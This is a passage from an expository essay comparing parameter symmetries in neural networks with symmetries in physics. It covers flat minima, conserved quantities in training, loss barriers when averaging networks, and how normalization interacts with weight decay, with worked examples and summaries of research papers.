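Parameter symmetries are more like the ship. Someone who can only submit inputs and look at outputs cannot tell which of two networks is running if they differ only by a rescaling, but anyone who opens the weights file can see the difference. The physicist T. D. Lee held that symmetry principles rest on the assumption that "it is impossible to observe certain basic quantities". Weights don't fit that assumption, because they are separate numbers in a computer's memory and can be read directly.

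Weights are redundant in a weaker sense, because there are more of them than are needed to specify a network's function. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) calculated the extent of this redundancy in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units, ten outputs and no activation function has 100 weights. At a typical setting, the weights can change in 25 independent directions without changing the function, so 75 numbers would be enough to specify it. In a ReLU network of the same size, rescaling accounts for only five such directions.

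For some purposes, only the function a network computes matters. Statisticians sometimes sample many networks to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, and equivalent copies only slow them down. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes methods that keep one representative of each group of equivalent networks, which is how physicists treat a gauge symmetry. Using these methods means deciding that only the function matters, but a different question about the same network may require the weights themselves.

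### From symmetries to what exists

The reasoning about the electric potential follows a common argument in the philosophy of physics, which López (2023) sets out in general form in *Should physical symmetries guide metaphysics?* According to this argument, if the laws are symmetric under some transformation, any quantity that the transformation changes is superfluous or undetectable, and we should leave it out of our account of what the world fundamentally contains. The argument rules out absolute velocity as well as the absolute value of the potential.

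López has two doubts about using the symmetries of equations to infer what exists. One is that somebody must choose which equations to examine. The equation for a weight on a perfect spring works equally well with time reversed, but air resistance adds a term that breaks the symmetry. Anyone who uses the first equation to argue that time has no direction has already decided that it is more fundamental than the second. The other doubt is that physicists often stipulate a symmetry before they have a theory. They require a theory of charged matter to keep its form under gauge transformations that vary from place to place, and they add the electromagnetic field to meet the requirement. López thinks that a rule for constructing acceptable theories is a poor guide to what exists.

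The second doubt makes physics look more like engineering, since on this view people impose symmetries in both. But the similarity is limited, because physicists who impose a symmetry that nature lacks will make false predictions, as those who relied on mirror symmetry did until 1957. An engineer who builds a network out of ReLU units gets rescaling symmetry with no risk that an experiment will show it to be absent.

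A network is also a useful test of the argument that López criticizes, because we know what it contains. The computer stores the weights and calculates the function from them, but if we looked only at the outputs, we might conclude that the weights were superfluous and the function was fundamental. Defenders of the argument could answer that it applies only to quantities nobody can detect by any means, and weights can be detected. That answer seems right, but it means that a parameter symmetry alone gives us no reason to treat two networks as one.

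### Swapped particles and swapped units

Permutation symmetry has very different consequences in physics and in networks, although it looks like the closest match between the two because both versions exchange things of the same kind.

Two balls placed at random in two boxes can be arranged in four ways, since each ball can go left or right. Two of these arrangements have one ball in each box. Two quantum particles, as French and Saatsi explain, have only three arrangements: both on the left, both on the right, or one in each box. Exchanging the particles doesn't produce a new arrangement. If the arrangements are equally likely, the chance of one particle in each box is a third, compared with a half for the balls.

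Some kinds of particle, such as photons, can share a state in this way. Electrons cannot. Physicists describe a pair of electrons by a wave function ψ(a, b), whose square gives the probability of finding one electron in state a and the other in state b. When the electrons change places, the wave function changes sign:

ψ(b, a) = −ψ(a, b)

The probability stays the same, because squaring removes the sign. But if both electrons were in state a, the equation would become ψ(a, a) = −ψ(a, a). Only zero equals its own negative, so the probability of finding two electrons in the same state is zero, which is the Pauli exclusion principle.

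French and Saatsi use it to explain why dying stars stop shrinking. When a star like the sun runs out of fuel, gravity makes it collapse. As it contracts, its electrons fill the lowest energy levels and then have to occupy higher ones. This takes energy and so resists further contraction, until the star settles as a white dwarf about the size of the earth. If electrons could share states as photons do, the collapse would not stop there.

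Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation this is. David Lewis thought that nothing stops the collapse, and that the star has run out of smaller states to enter. Bradford Skow, whose objection French and Saatsi discuss, answers that the electrons never run out of states, because there are always infinitely many empty levels at higher energies. On his view an outward pressure stops the star, and the explanation is an ordinary causal one, even though no repulsive force between electrons produces that pressure. French and Saatsi reply that the exclusion principle does make a smaller radius impossible for a star with a given mass and number of electrons. They also point to table salt, where the exclusion principle contributes to the energy that holds sodium and chlorine together. That contribution corresponds to none of the four known forces, and Skow's account of pressure does not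 extend to it. The salt example is the more convincing reply, but either way the outcome depends on how electrons behave under exchange, and Skow questions only whether that dependence is non-causal.

Hidden units behave like the balls. Suppose that a computer gives each of two hidden units one of two settings, A or B, at random. The four possible results, AA, AB, BA and BB, are equally likely, so half of the networks have one unit of each kind. AB and BA compute the same function, but they count as separate results because the computer stores them differently. Nothing prevents two units from having the same setting, so networks have no exclusion principle either. The order of the units matters when an engineer averages the weights of two networks, because averaging pairs the units by position.

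Swap symmetry isn't a sufficient explanation on its own in either physics or networks. The philosopher Simon Saunders has argued that classical particles can also be indistinguishable and still follow classical statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he infers that indistinguishability alone can't account for the difference between classical and quantum statistics. The exclusion principle needs the rest of quantum mechanics, including wave functions that can change sign. Similarly, a parameter symmetry might have consequences when combined with a training rule. But every hidden unit has an address in memory, and electrons have no known physical equivalent.

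### Flat minima

Even when a symmetry explains nothing, it can show that a proposed explanation is wrong. Researchers have long suspected that some trained networks generalize well (do well on examples not seen in training) because their weights lie in a flat part of the loss. The idea is that if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, the network does not depend on fine details of its training data.

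If the earlier two-weight network has the loss ½(uv − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both minima, since each gives uv = 1 and a loss of zero. The curvature in the steepest direction at a minimum is u² + v², which is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 in that direction raises the loss to about 0.01 at the first point and to 0.5 at the second. By this measure, the second minimum is about fifty times sharper than the first.

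Yet both networks compute f(x) = x, so they generalize equally well. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this argument about ReLU networks in 2017, showing that rescaling could make a minimum as sharp as they liked without changing the function. Raw flatness therefore cannot explain why a network generalizes.

López describes a similar principle for physics: quantities that differ between two experiments related by a symmetry cannot explain why the results agree. He worries that someone might go on to deny that such quantities are real, which would require a strict view that we should believe only in what the data require. The argument about flatness doesn't need that step. The curvature of 100.01 is real and measurable, but it has no effect on what the finished network does with new examples.

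Flatness and generalization may still go together among the networks that training produces, since ordinary training does not usually start from weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1). We can also improve the measure by changing each weight by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed distance. Raising both weights by 10 per cent turns (1, 1) into (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) into (11, 0.11). The product is 1.21 in both cases, so the loss rises to 0.022 for each. Jungmin Kwon and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, called adaptive sharpness, in 2021.

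Correcting for the symmetry removes the objection but doesn't show that flatness explains anything. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several versions of adaptive sharpness across image and language models, most of them transformers. Overall, sharpness predicted generalization poorly, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. Marvin da Silva, Felix Dangel and Sageev Oore argued in 2025 that these measures had corrected for too few symmetries. Measuring sharpness by percentage changes to single weights corrects for rescaling, but not for the larger symmetry between queries and keys in attention. They defined sharpness so that all equivalent settings of the weights count as one point, and found strong correlations with generalization in the transformers they tested, which classified images and text. This gives the flatness hypothesis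 some support, but the correlations could have another cause, such as the learning rate, which Andriushchenko and colleagues had found to be related to sharpness.

### Balls of gas and rates of learning

The same reasoning applies to the quantities conserved during training. Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, argues in the blog post *PSA* that these quantities are "mostly boring". In physics, he points out, systems with different values of a conserved quantity often behave very differently. For example, a ball of gas with a lot of energy and angular momentum behaves differently from one with little of either. But two networks that differ only by a symmetry "behave basically the same way", so the conserved quantity only gives the position of the weights along a direction in which the loss is flat. He thinks this may be useful for bookkeeping in a long calculation,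 but is little help in understanding what happens inside a model.

Some symmetries belong to a particular trained network rather than to its architecture, and these might be more informative. One reader's reply to *PSA* gives the example of a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output. From this symmetry we learn that the network has an unused unit. Bushnaq doubts that the conserved quantities associated with such symmetries are any more interesting than the others. The example supports him, because once we know the unit is unused, the values of its outgoing weights give no further information about what the network computes.

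About finished networks, Bushnaq is right, for the same reason that Dinh and colleagues were. A network in training is another matter. Another reader objected that rescaling changes the gradient even though it leaves the loss alone: if a weight becomes ten times larger, the slope of the loss with respect to it becomes ten times smaller. The two-weight network shows what this does to learning. Let the target be 6x again, and write e for the error uv − 6. Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −e·v and v at the rate −e·u, so

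de/dt = −(u² + v²)·e

The error therefore shrinks faster when u² + v² is larger. This sum depends on the function and on the conserved quantity u² − v²:

(u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4(uv)²

For a given product uv, a network with more unequal weights learns faster. If one network starts at (1, 1) and another at (10, 0.1), they initially compute the same function, but u² − v² is 0 for the first and 99.99 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first needs about fifty steps to bring uv within 0.05 of 6, whereas the second reaches 6.003 in one step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first comes within 0.03 of the target after four steps, but the second overshoots. Its product jumps from 1 to 51 and then to 526, and training never recovers. These two networks differ as much as Bushnaq's two balls of gas.

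Larger networks show the same dependence. Zhao and colleagues report that conserved quantities appear in proven bounds on how fast training converges from unequal starting weights. They also report that in small two-layer networks, these quantities correlated strongly with both the speed of convergence and the sharpness of the minimum reached.

Engineers can also exploit the difference. In a method called teleportation, they pause training, use a symmetry to move the weights to a point with the same loss but a steeper gradient, and then resume. The reader who pointed out that rescaling changes the gradient took the opposite approach, keeping the gradients as small as possible. He reported that this sped up learning considerably and let him train networks more than 100 layers deep without residual connections, though he gave no data and thought that normalization now has much the same effect.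 The two methods need not conflict, because in the two-weight network a steeper gradient speeds up learning only until the steps overshoot. Zhao and colleagues also describe experiments in which teleporting to points with different sharpness helped the final network generalize better. This is compatible with the argument against raw flatness, because although teleporting leaves the function unchanged, training then follows a different path and can arrive at a different function.

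All these effects depend on a training rule that lacks the symmetry. In 2015 Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues designed a rule for ReLU networks, Path-SGD, that is invariant under rescaling. For the two-weight network, it divides the gradient for each weight by the square of the other weight. With very small steps, u then changes at the rate −e/v and v at the rate −e/u, so the error changes at the rate −2e from any starting point where neither weight is zero. The networks that start at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore learn at the same speed, and the second remains a rescaled copy of the first. This rule also has a conserved quantity, the ratio u/v, which stays at 1 in the first network and at 100 in the second. Here Bushnaq's objection holds without exception, since the ratio affects neither what the network learns nor how quickly.

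## Testing an explanation by removing the symmetry

An engineer can build a neural network without permutation symmetry, train it on the same data as an ordinary network, and compare the two. When a symmetry is chosen by designers, an experiment can therefore answer French and Saatsi's question of what would have been different without it. No such experiment is possible for a symmetry in the laws of nature, because nobody can remove it.

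The comparison is informative only if removing the symmetry changes nothing else that matters. Replacing ReLU with tanh, for example, removes rescaling symmetry but also limits each unit's output and adds a sign-flip symmetry. If the tanh network learned faster, any of these changes could be the reason. A clean test would change only the symmetry, leaving the network able to compute the same functions and learn them as easily.

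Researchers have put most of their effort into testing whether permutation symmetry explains why averaging the weights of two good networks usually gives a bad one.

### The barrier between two trained networks

Suppose that an engineer trains two networks with the same architecture on the same data, but from different random starting weights. They usually end up about equally accurate. Along the straight line from one set of weights to the other, however, the loss rises and then falls again. Researchers call the height of this rise the loss barrier, and often measure it halfway along:

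barrier = L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))

A very small network shows how permutation symmetry could be responsible. It has two hidden units, each of which adds a bias to the input and squares the result:

f(x) = (x + a)² + (x + b)²

Training adjusts only a and b. If the correct output is 2x² + 2, the settings (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both produce it exactly, because they are the same network with its units in a different order. Their average is (0, 0), which computes 2x² and is wrong by 2 for every input. With half the squared error as the loss, the barrier is 2. If we swap the units of one network before averaging, the two networks become identical and the barrier disappears.

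Two networks that start from different random weights won't be exact reordered copies of each other. But Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that if we allow for reordering, there will probably be no barrier between networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (the usual form, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step). They called the conjecture bold, and offered a preliminary theoretical result and a large set of experiments that had failed to refute it.

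### Saddle points and valleys

If the inputs in the small example average 0 and their squares average 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = 2(a + b)² + ½(a² + b² − 2)²

Swapping a and b leaves the loss unchanged. Where a = b, the two units are identical and the loss is 2 + 4a² + 2a⁴, which is lowest at (0, 0). Moving from there towards (1, −1) lowers the loss further. So (0, 0) is a saddle point, like a mountain pass that is the lowest point on the ridge and the highest point on the road across it. Every continuous path from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) must cross the line a = b, where the loss is at least 2.

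Permutation symmetry creates such points in larger networks too. If two units have identical weights, swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so the loss must have the same slope for both. Gradient descent then keeps their weights identical, and the network behaves like one with one fewer unit. Wherever that smaller network has a minimum, the larger one has a point where the slope is zero, which is often a saddle.

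Johanni Brea and colleagues, who described these points in 2019, also found valleys of constant loss leading away from them. When two units have the same incoming weights, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so shifting all of one unit's outgoing weight to the other leaves the output unchanged. The unit with no outgoing weight can then change its incoming weights freely and take over the role of any other unit. Like the empty square in a sliding puzzle, it makes room to reorder the layer in any way without changing the loss. Berfin Şimşek and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the smallest network that can reach zero loss does so only at isolated points, all reorderings of one another, then adding one unit to each layer joins these points into a single connected set.

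These valleys bend, so the average of two networks, which lies on the straight line between them, can be bad even when a level path connects them.

### Reordering before averaging

In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues developed practical ways to test the conjecture. They trained two networks, reordered the hidden units of one to match the other, and then averaged their weights. The reordering is a clean intervention in that it does not change what either network computes.

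The right order is hard to find because the units of VGG-16, for example, can be ordered in about 10^35160 ways. One method runs both networks on the training data and pairs units that respond alike. Another, called weight matching, uses only the weights and looks for the order that brings the two sets closest together. Finding the best order for all layers at once is intractable, so the algorithm reorders one layer while holding the others fixed. Reordering a single layer is equivalent to the problem of assigning workers to jobs, which computers can solve quickly. The algorithm goes through the layers in random order until no reordering brings the weights closer, usually within seconds or a few minutes. A third method learns the order by training to minimize the loss of the averaged network. It worked best but took far more computation.

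Reordering substantially lowered the barrier for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues produced the first pair of separately trained ResNets with no barrier, but these networks were 32 times the usual width. Much of the barrier remained for CIFAR-10 networks of ordinary width and for ImageNet networks.

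The barrier after reordering was high early in training and fell gradually. The number of possible orders is the same throughout, so having a huge number to choose from can't be enough to remove the barrier. The networks apparently have to learn similar units first. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier. Ordinary training does not seem to find such solutions, so the conjecture is about training as well as the architecture.

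Experiments on pairs of networks also do not test a stronger claim. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the conjecture, in which the right order for a network's neurons may depend on which network it is paired with, from a strong version, in which one order per network works for every pair. Only the strong version would allow many networks to be averaged at once.

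### Very wide networks

A more recent result casts doubt on the explanation at the widths where reordering works best. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging very wide networks without reordering them hardly lowered accuracy. For a ResNet with 20 layers and 32 times the usual width, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original networks, and 5.1 points less accurate when weight matching was used. Reordering helped on MNIST but did worse on average in the other three comparisons, although each figure comes from only three pairs and varies widely. Even shuffling the units at random before averaging did little harm.

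Ito and colleagues' explanation doesn't involve matching units. In the second layer of the averaged network, the average of the two networks' weights acts on the average of their signals, which gives four terms, each a quarter of its normal size. Two of these terms apply one network's weights to the other's signals, and they nearly vanish in very wide networks. That leaves a quarter of the sum of the two original outputs, and each further layer halves this again. The averaged network therefore ranks the classes much as the sum of the two networks' scores would, but its own scores are much smaller. Small scores mean low confidence, which keeps the loss high, so Ito and colleagues rescale the scores before they measure the barrier.

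They trace the effect to the weights responding to only a few directions in the incoming signal. Weight decay encourages this, and averaging failed when they weakened the decay.

If almost any order removes the barrier, a mismatch between orders does not explain much, though the result is still compatible with the conjecture, which requires only that some order removes it. The better evidence for permutation symmetry comes from networks of moderate width. Lim and colleagues used weight matching on ResNets with eight times the usual width and cut the barrier from 2.64 to 0.51. They did not rescale the scores, so low confidence may account for part of the original barrier. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds a more complicated effect of width. In two-layer ReLU networks, the barrier that remains after reordering falls, rises and then falls again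 as the networks get wider.

### Other symmetries and transformers

Rescaling, like permutation, can produce a barrier. In the two-weight network, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), gives 3.025x. Replacing (10, 0.1) with (100, 0.01) raises this to about 25.5x. Reordering cannot help because there is only one hidden unit. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily large in deeper networks too, even when reordering is allowed. It suggests that such barriers are rare in practice because training reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

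Attention layers have more symmetries than ordinary layers, and most of them are not reorderings of units. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) matches networks using rotations and other invertible transformations as well as permutations. It found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained vision transformers, and also between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

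Some symmetries don't affect averaging. In a mixture-of-experts network, a gate scores several subnetworks, called experts, and the scores determine which experts process each token. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) shows that it doesn't change the barrier either. Only the order of the experts does. Whether a symmetry produces a barrier therefore depends on what averaging does to the settings the symmetry connects.

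### Networks with fewer symmetries

Lim and colleagues tested the conjecture by removing permutation symmetry from the architecture. If the symmetry causes the barrier, networks without it should average well with no reordering.

One design selects some of each unit's incoming weights, in a different pattern for each unit, and fixes them at random values that training cannot change. In the MNIST networks, each hidden unit had 64 such weights. The fixed weights had to be large; their typical size was 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights. Both networks in a pair had the same fixed weights in the same places.

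The other design replaces the activation function with a gate that mixes the units:

σ(z) = s(F·z) × z

Here z lists the units' weighted sums, F is a fixed random matrix, s is the logistic curve, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The gate multiplies each unit's sum by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on all the units. Lim and colleagues proved that the gate removes both permutation and rescaling symmetry. They proved only that the fixed-weight design removes permutation symmetry, and only when the fixed weights are zero.

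The table gives the barriers, averaged over at least five pairs. The third task was to predict the subject areas of computer-science papers from a network of 169,343 papers and their citations.

| Network and task | Ordinary | Ordinary, reordered | Gate | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
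| Graph network, paper citations | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A classifier that gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes the same probability would have a loss of 2.3, so the averages of ordinary ResNets were worse than guessing uniformly. On MNIST, the fixed weights lowered the barrier from 0.188 to −0.012, so the average was slightly better than the two networks it came from.

Removing the symmetry also changed training. Lim and colleagues trained 300 small ResNets of each design and followed the straight line from each network's starting weights to its final weights. The training loss fell all the way along this line for 26 per cent of the ordinary networks, 87 per cent of those with the gate, and all of those with fixed weights.

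They also trained Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. The distribution they used has one peak, but permutation symmetry means that each good setting has many equally good counterparts. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary Bayesian network with 16 layers reached 13.5 per cent accuracy, barely above chance, while one with some weights fixed to remove the symmetry reached 55.2 per cent. Fixing weights helped a 110-layer ResNet much less, raising accuracy from 75.7 to 77.4 per cent, and did not help a 20-layer ResNet.

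ResNets with fixed weights trained more slowly and were less accurate. Ordinary ResNets needed about 11 passes through the data to reach 70 per cent training accuracy, but those with the most and largest fixed weights needed up to 72. Among 10,000 small ResNets of each design, the ordinary ones averaged 73.8 per cent accuracy on test pictures and those with fixed weights averaged 64.0 per cent.

### Removing the symmetry without removing the barrier

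The network with two biases shows two ways in which a removal can go wrong. Suppose an engineer fixes the second unit's incoming weight at 2:

f(x) = (x + a)² + (2x + b)²

Swapping a and b now changes the function, so the symmetry is gone. But every function this network can compute has 5x² as its leading term, so it cannot learn 2x² + 2. If the target becomes 5x² + 5, the settings (2, −1) and (−2, 1) both fit it exactly, and the average of the two settings is wrong by 5 for every input. Removing the symmetry therefore changed what the network can learn but did not eliminate the barrier.

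Lim and colleagues got a similar result in one of their own checks, where they fixed each unit's bias at a different value. This should also stop units from changing places, but the ResNets' barriers were between 3.8 and 10.6, no lower than with the symmetry intact.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* examines this problem by repeating the fixed-weight design with the fixed weights set to zero, the case covered by Lim and colleagues' proof. The barrier stayed high, and reordering the units lowered it about as well as in ordinary networks. The networks averaged well without reordering only when the fixed weights were large.

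The proposed explanation is that real data are repetitive. A unit with no connection to one pixel can usually use a neighbouring pixel of almost the same brightness. Two units with different missing connections can therefore still perform each other's roles on real pictures, though not on every possible input. Training tends to favour small weights, so separate runs can still assign the same roles to different units if exchanging those roles requires only slightly larger weights.

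An experiment with artificial data supports this account. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* varied the number of independent directions in the data for networks that had 64 hidden units with large fixed weights. With only two directions, many units could exchange roles with little effect, and averaging reduced training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points. The drop was 15.7 points with 8 directions and 6.1 points with 32.

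Strict permutation symmetry means that swapping units leaves the output unchanged for every input. Engineers can remove this symmetry with almost no effect on the barrier, so the barrier does not depend on it. The barrier seems to depend on a looser condition, that units are interchangeable on the data the network actually receives. The architecture can guarantee this condition, but the condition can also result from the data when the architecture does not guarantee it.

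### Other explanations for the lower barrier

Large fixed weights may also lower the barrier for a reason unrelated to symmetry. Both networks in a pair contain the same fixed weights, and averaging leaves them unchanged. If these weights dominate each unit's sum, the two networks are already very similar. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* proves that in a ReLU layer of this kind, the averaged layer's output is close to the average of the two original outputs. The proof requires the fixed weights to be large and shared, but not to differ from unit to unit.

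Several of Lim and colleagues' results also suggest that the fixed weights do more than stop units from changing places. A network's starting and final weights have their units in the same order because they come from the same run, yet fixing some weights greatly improved the path between them. It also made it easier for other programs to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, including programs designed to ignore the order of units. One of these predicted 94 per cent of the variation in accuracy, up from 86 per cent. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than symmetry, such as the size of the fixed weights, may contribute.

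Lim and colleagues' measurements count against some rival explanations of why networks with fixed weights average well. Pairs of small ResNets with fixed weights were farther apart, per weight, than ordinary pairs, so closeness does not seem to be the reason. Having learned less does not seem to explain it either. Graph networks with fixed weights fit their training data less closely than ordinary ones (71 against 85 per cent accuracy), but those with the gate had almost the same accuracy as those with fixed weights and a barrier about nine times as high. Raising the learning rate to its full value over one pass through the data instead of 20 also made little difference to the comparison. Lim and colleagues repeated the Bayesian and accuracy-prediction experiments with smaller ordinary networks, to match the number of trainable weights, and the results hardly changed. They do not report the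 same control for averaging.

The best evidence that interchangeability itself matters comes from another experiment in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. Every fixed weight was zero, so no large shared weights could help. The data consisted of two random numbers, each copied into between one and ten of a network's 20 inputs, and each connection had a 15 per cent chance of being trainable. With one copy of each number, most units could read at most one of the two, so they could not easily exchange roles, and the networks averaged well. With ten copies, a unit had about an 80 per cent chance of being able to read any given number, and the barrier was high. The test does not completely isolate the effect of interchangeability, because the networks with one copy also had fewer units that could combine the two numbers.

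It may be impossible to remove the symmetry by fixing weights without changing anything else about the network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* proves that when fixed weights dominate, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random, untrained hidden units, and there are functions it cannot approximate well. Lim and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide networks with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function. But their proof assumes that the number of fixed weights per unit grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width, and it does not show that training would find the right weights.

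A more decisive experiment would compare two networks with one hidden layer and the same number of large fixed incoming weights. In one, the fixed weights would differ from unit to unit. In the other, every unit would have the same fixed weights, so permutation symmetry would remain. The engineer would train pairs of each design to the same loss and average each pair. If both designs averaged well, the large fixed weights would be responsible. If only the design with different fixed weights averaged well, and reordering the units removed the barrier in the other design, it would be much harder to doubt that interchangeable units cause the barrier.

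## What chosen symmetries predict

A network's permutation symmetry follows from its architecture by algebra, so it can be established without training the network. No experiment could refute it, whereas experiments can refute a proposed natural symmetry, as they did with mirror symmetry in 1957. A critic can therefore object that a chosen symmetry predicts only what engineers have already put in.

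The objection is correct about the symmetry itself, but researchers also make two other kinds of claim. Some are theorems about the symmetry's consequences, such as the result that gradient descent keeps identical hidden units identical. Experiments can't refute these theorems, though they may surprise people who know the architecture well. Others are hypotheses about what training does in practice, which experiments could refute. For example, Entezari and colleagues conjecture that reordering the units of separately trained networks will usually remove the loss barrier between them.

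### Normalized weights and the size of a step

Scale invariance has some of the least expected consequences. When a normalization layer follows a set of weights w, multiplying them all by a positive number c leaves the loss unchanged:

L(c·w) = L(w)

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, start from two facts that follow from this equation. The loss has no slope in the direction of w, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights. And differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

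∇L(c·w) = ∇L(w)/c

so doubling the weights halves the gradient.

Only the direction of w affects the output, so a step matters only through how far it turns that direction. Suppose that the weights and the gradient both have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step turns the weights by about 5.7 degrees. If the weights were twice as long, the step would be half as long and would turn them by only 1.4 degrees, a quarter as much. The effective size of a step is therefore

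η/‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weights.

Each step also makes the weights longer. Because the step is at right angles to them, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²·‖∇L(w)‖²

Under gradient flow the length of the weights would stay constant, but with finite steps it grows and the effective step shrinks. This growth corrects for a learning rate that is too large, because large steps lengthen the weights quickly. According to Li and Arora, *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* proved that, under mild assumptions, gradient descent with batch normalization approaches a point where the slope is zero for any fixed learning rate.

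Eventually the learning rate η has almost no effect on how far each step turns the weights. Let G be the size the gradient would have if the weights had length 1, and suppose G stays roughly constant. Then ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²G² per step, and after a large number of steps t, each further step turns the weights by about 1/√(2t) radians. This angle does not depend on η, so after 5,000 steps each further step turns the weights by about 0.57 degrees, whether the learning rate is 0.1 or 1.

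### Weight decay as a growing learning rate

People usually think of weight decay as a way to help a network generalize by keeping its weights small. For normalized weights, that can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking them does not change the function. It does change the effective step, and Li and Arora worked out exactly how. With ρ = 1 − ηλ, one step of gradient descent with weight decay is

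w_(t+1) = ρ·w_t − η·∇L(w_t)

Now let v_t = w_t/ρ^t, which undoes all the shrinking up to step t. Since v_t is a positive multiple of w_t, both give the same network. Dividing the equation by ρ^(t+1), and using the fact that ∇L(w_t) = ∇L(v_t)/ρ^t, gives

v_(t+1) = v_t − η·ρ^(−2t−1)·∇L(v_t)

This describes training without weight decay, but with a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/ρ² at every step. The networks in the two runs compute the same function at every step, even though the weights in the second keep growing.

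A similar result holds with momentum, though the growth is faster. For common settings (a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9), the learning rate must rise by about 0.1 per cent per step. Li and Arora tried this on a 32-layer ResNet trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Their learning rate grew by 48 per cent with each pass through the data, which over 80 passes would multiply it by about 44 trillion. They admit that such a schedule "seems absurd at first sight", and as far as they knew, nobody had successfully trained a network with one before. The network trained normally because normalization cancelled the effect of its exponentially growing weights.

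Engineers usually cut the learning rate a few times during training, often by a factor of ten, and the exact equivalence requires a correction to the momentum at each cut. Li and Arora left the correction out and found that performance hardly changed. They also had to freeze the last layer, which lacks scale invariance, and the adjustable scale and shift in batch normalization, because otherwise some numbers grew too large for the computer's 32-bit format.

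Translating the cuts into the new schedule also showed that when the learning rate is growing fast, dividing it by ten helps for only about one pass through the data, because the growth soon makes up for the cut. The cut is essential when the rate is growing slowly, since the network would otherwise need hundreds of passes to adjust.

Li and Arora also describe a case in which normalization and weight decay each work alone but fail together. A single layer receives random numbers and is trained to tell whether the first is positive. With weight decay alone, training can get very close to the best setting. With normalization alone, the steps shrink and training settles on the right answer. With both, the gradient near the right answer becomes too small to offset the decay, so the weights shrink. Smaller weights have larger gradients, and eventually a single step moves the layer away from the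 right answer. The error keeps returning to a level proportional to √(ηλ), however large the batches are.

The proof of the main result treats the weights and the learning rate as a single state. Multiplying the weights by c and the learning rate by c² gives an equivalent state, as long as ηλ stays the same. Tanaka and Kunin's two networks, which differed only in the scale of their initial weights, had different loss curves because the learning rate was not scaled to match. So a symmetry of the loss can become a symmetry of training if the engineer also transforms the training rule.

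All of this follows from the design, as the critic says. But engineers had combined normalization with weight decay for years without knowing that they were in effect raising the learning rate exponentially. Scale invariance also shows which part of the design is responsible, since the same theorem covers batch normalization and several other kinds.

### Language models that are only nearly scale-invariant

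When weight decay and finite steps act together, the shrinking and the growth eventually balance. For plain gradient descent, this happens when 2ηλ‖w‖² equals η²‖∇L(w)‖², and each step then turns the weights by about

√(2ηλ)

radians. With the settings above but no momentum, the turn is 0.01 radians. The formula does not mention the data, and the learning rate and weight decay appear only as a product.

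Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, examined how much of this holds in language models, whose weights are not perfectly scale-invariant. They trained LLaMA-type models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In AdamW, too, the size of each update relative to the weights eventually depends only on ηλ.

This matters to engineers who tune the learning rate η on a small model and then reuse it on a large one. A popular method, μP, divides the learning rate by m when a network becomes m times wider. The product ηλ then falls too, unless the weight decay λ is multiplied by m to keep it constant. Kosson and colleagues found that the best learning rate carried over well from narrow to wide models when the product was constant, and poorly in long runs when it was not. Early in training, wider networks need smaller relative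 updates, which is the assumption behind μP. For most of training, however, networks of different widths needed relative updates of about the same size, which a constant product provides.

Kosson and colleagues also compared a run at the original settings with one that used a sixteenth of the learning rate and sixteen times the weight decay. Relative to the weights, the updates in the modified run should start at a sixteenth of the size of those in the original run and gradually catch up. They did, but they caught up sooner than a simple model of random, unrelated gradients predicted. Kosson and colleagues suspect that successive gradients are correlated and that momentum strengthens the effect. The theorem about exact scale invariance still holds, but the prediction about real language models was partly wrong. Such predictions depend on assumptions about the gradients as well as on the symmetry,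 and experiments can test those assumptions.

### Three hypotheses about symmetry breaking

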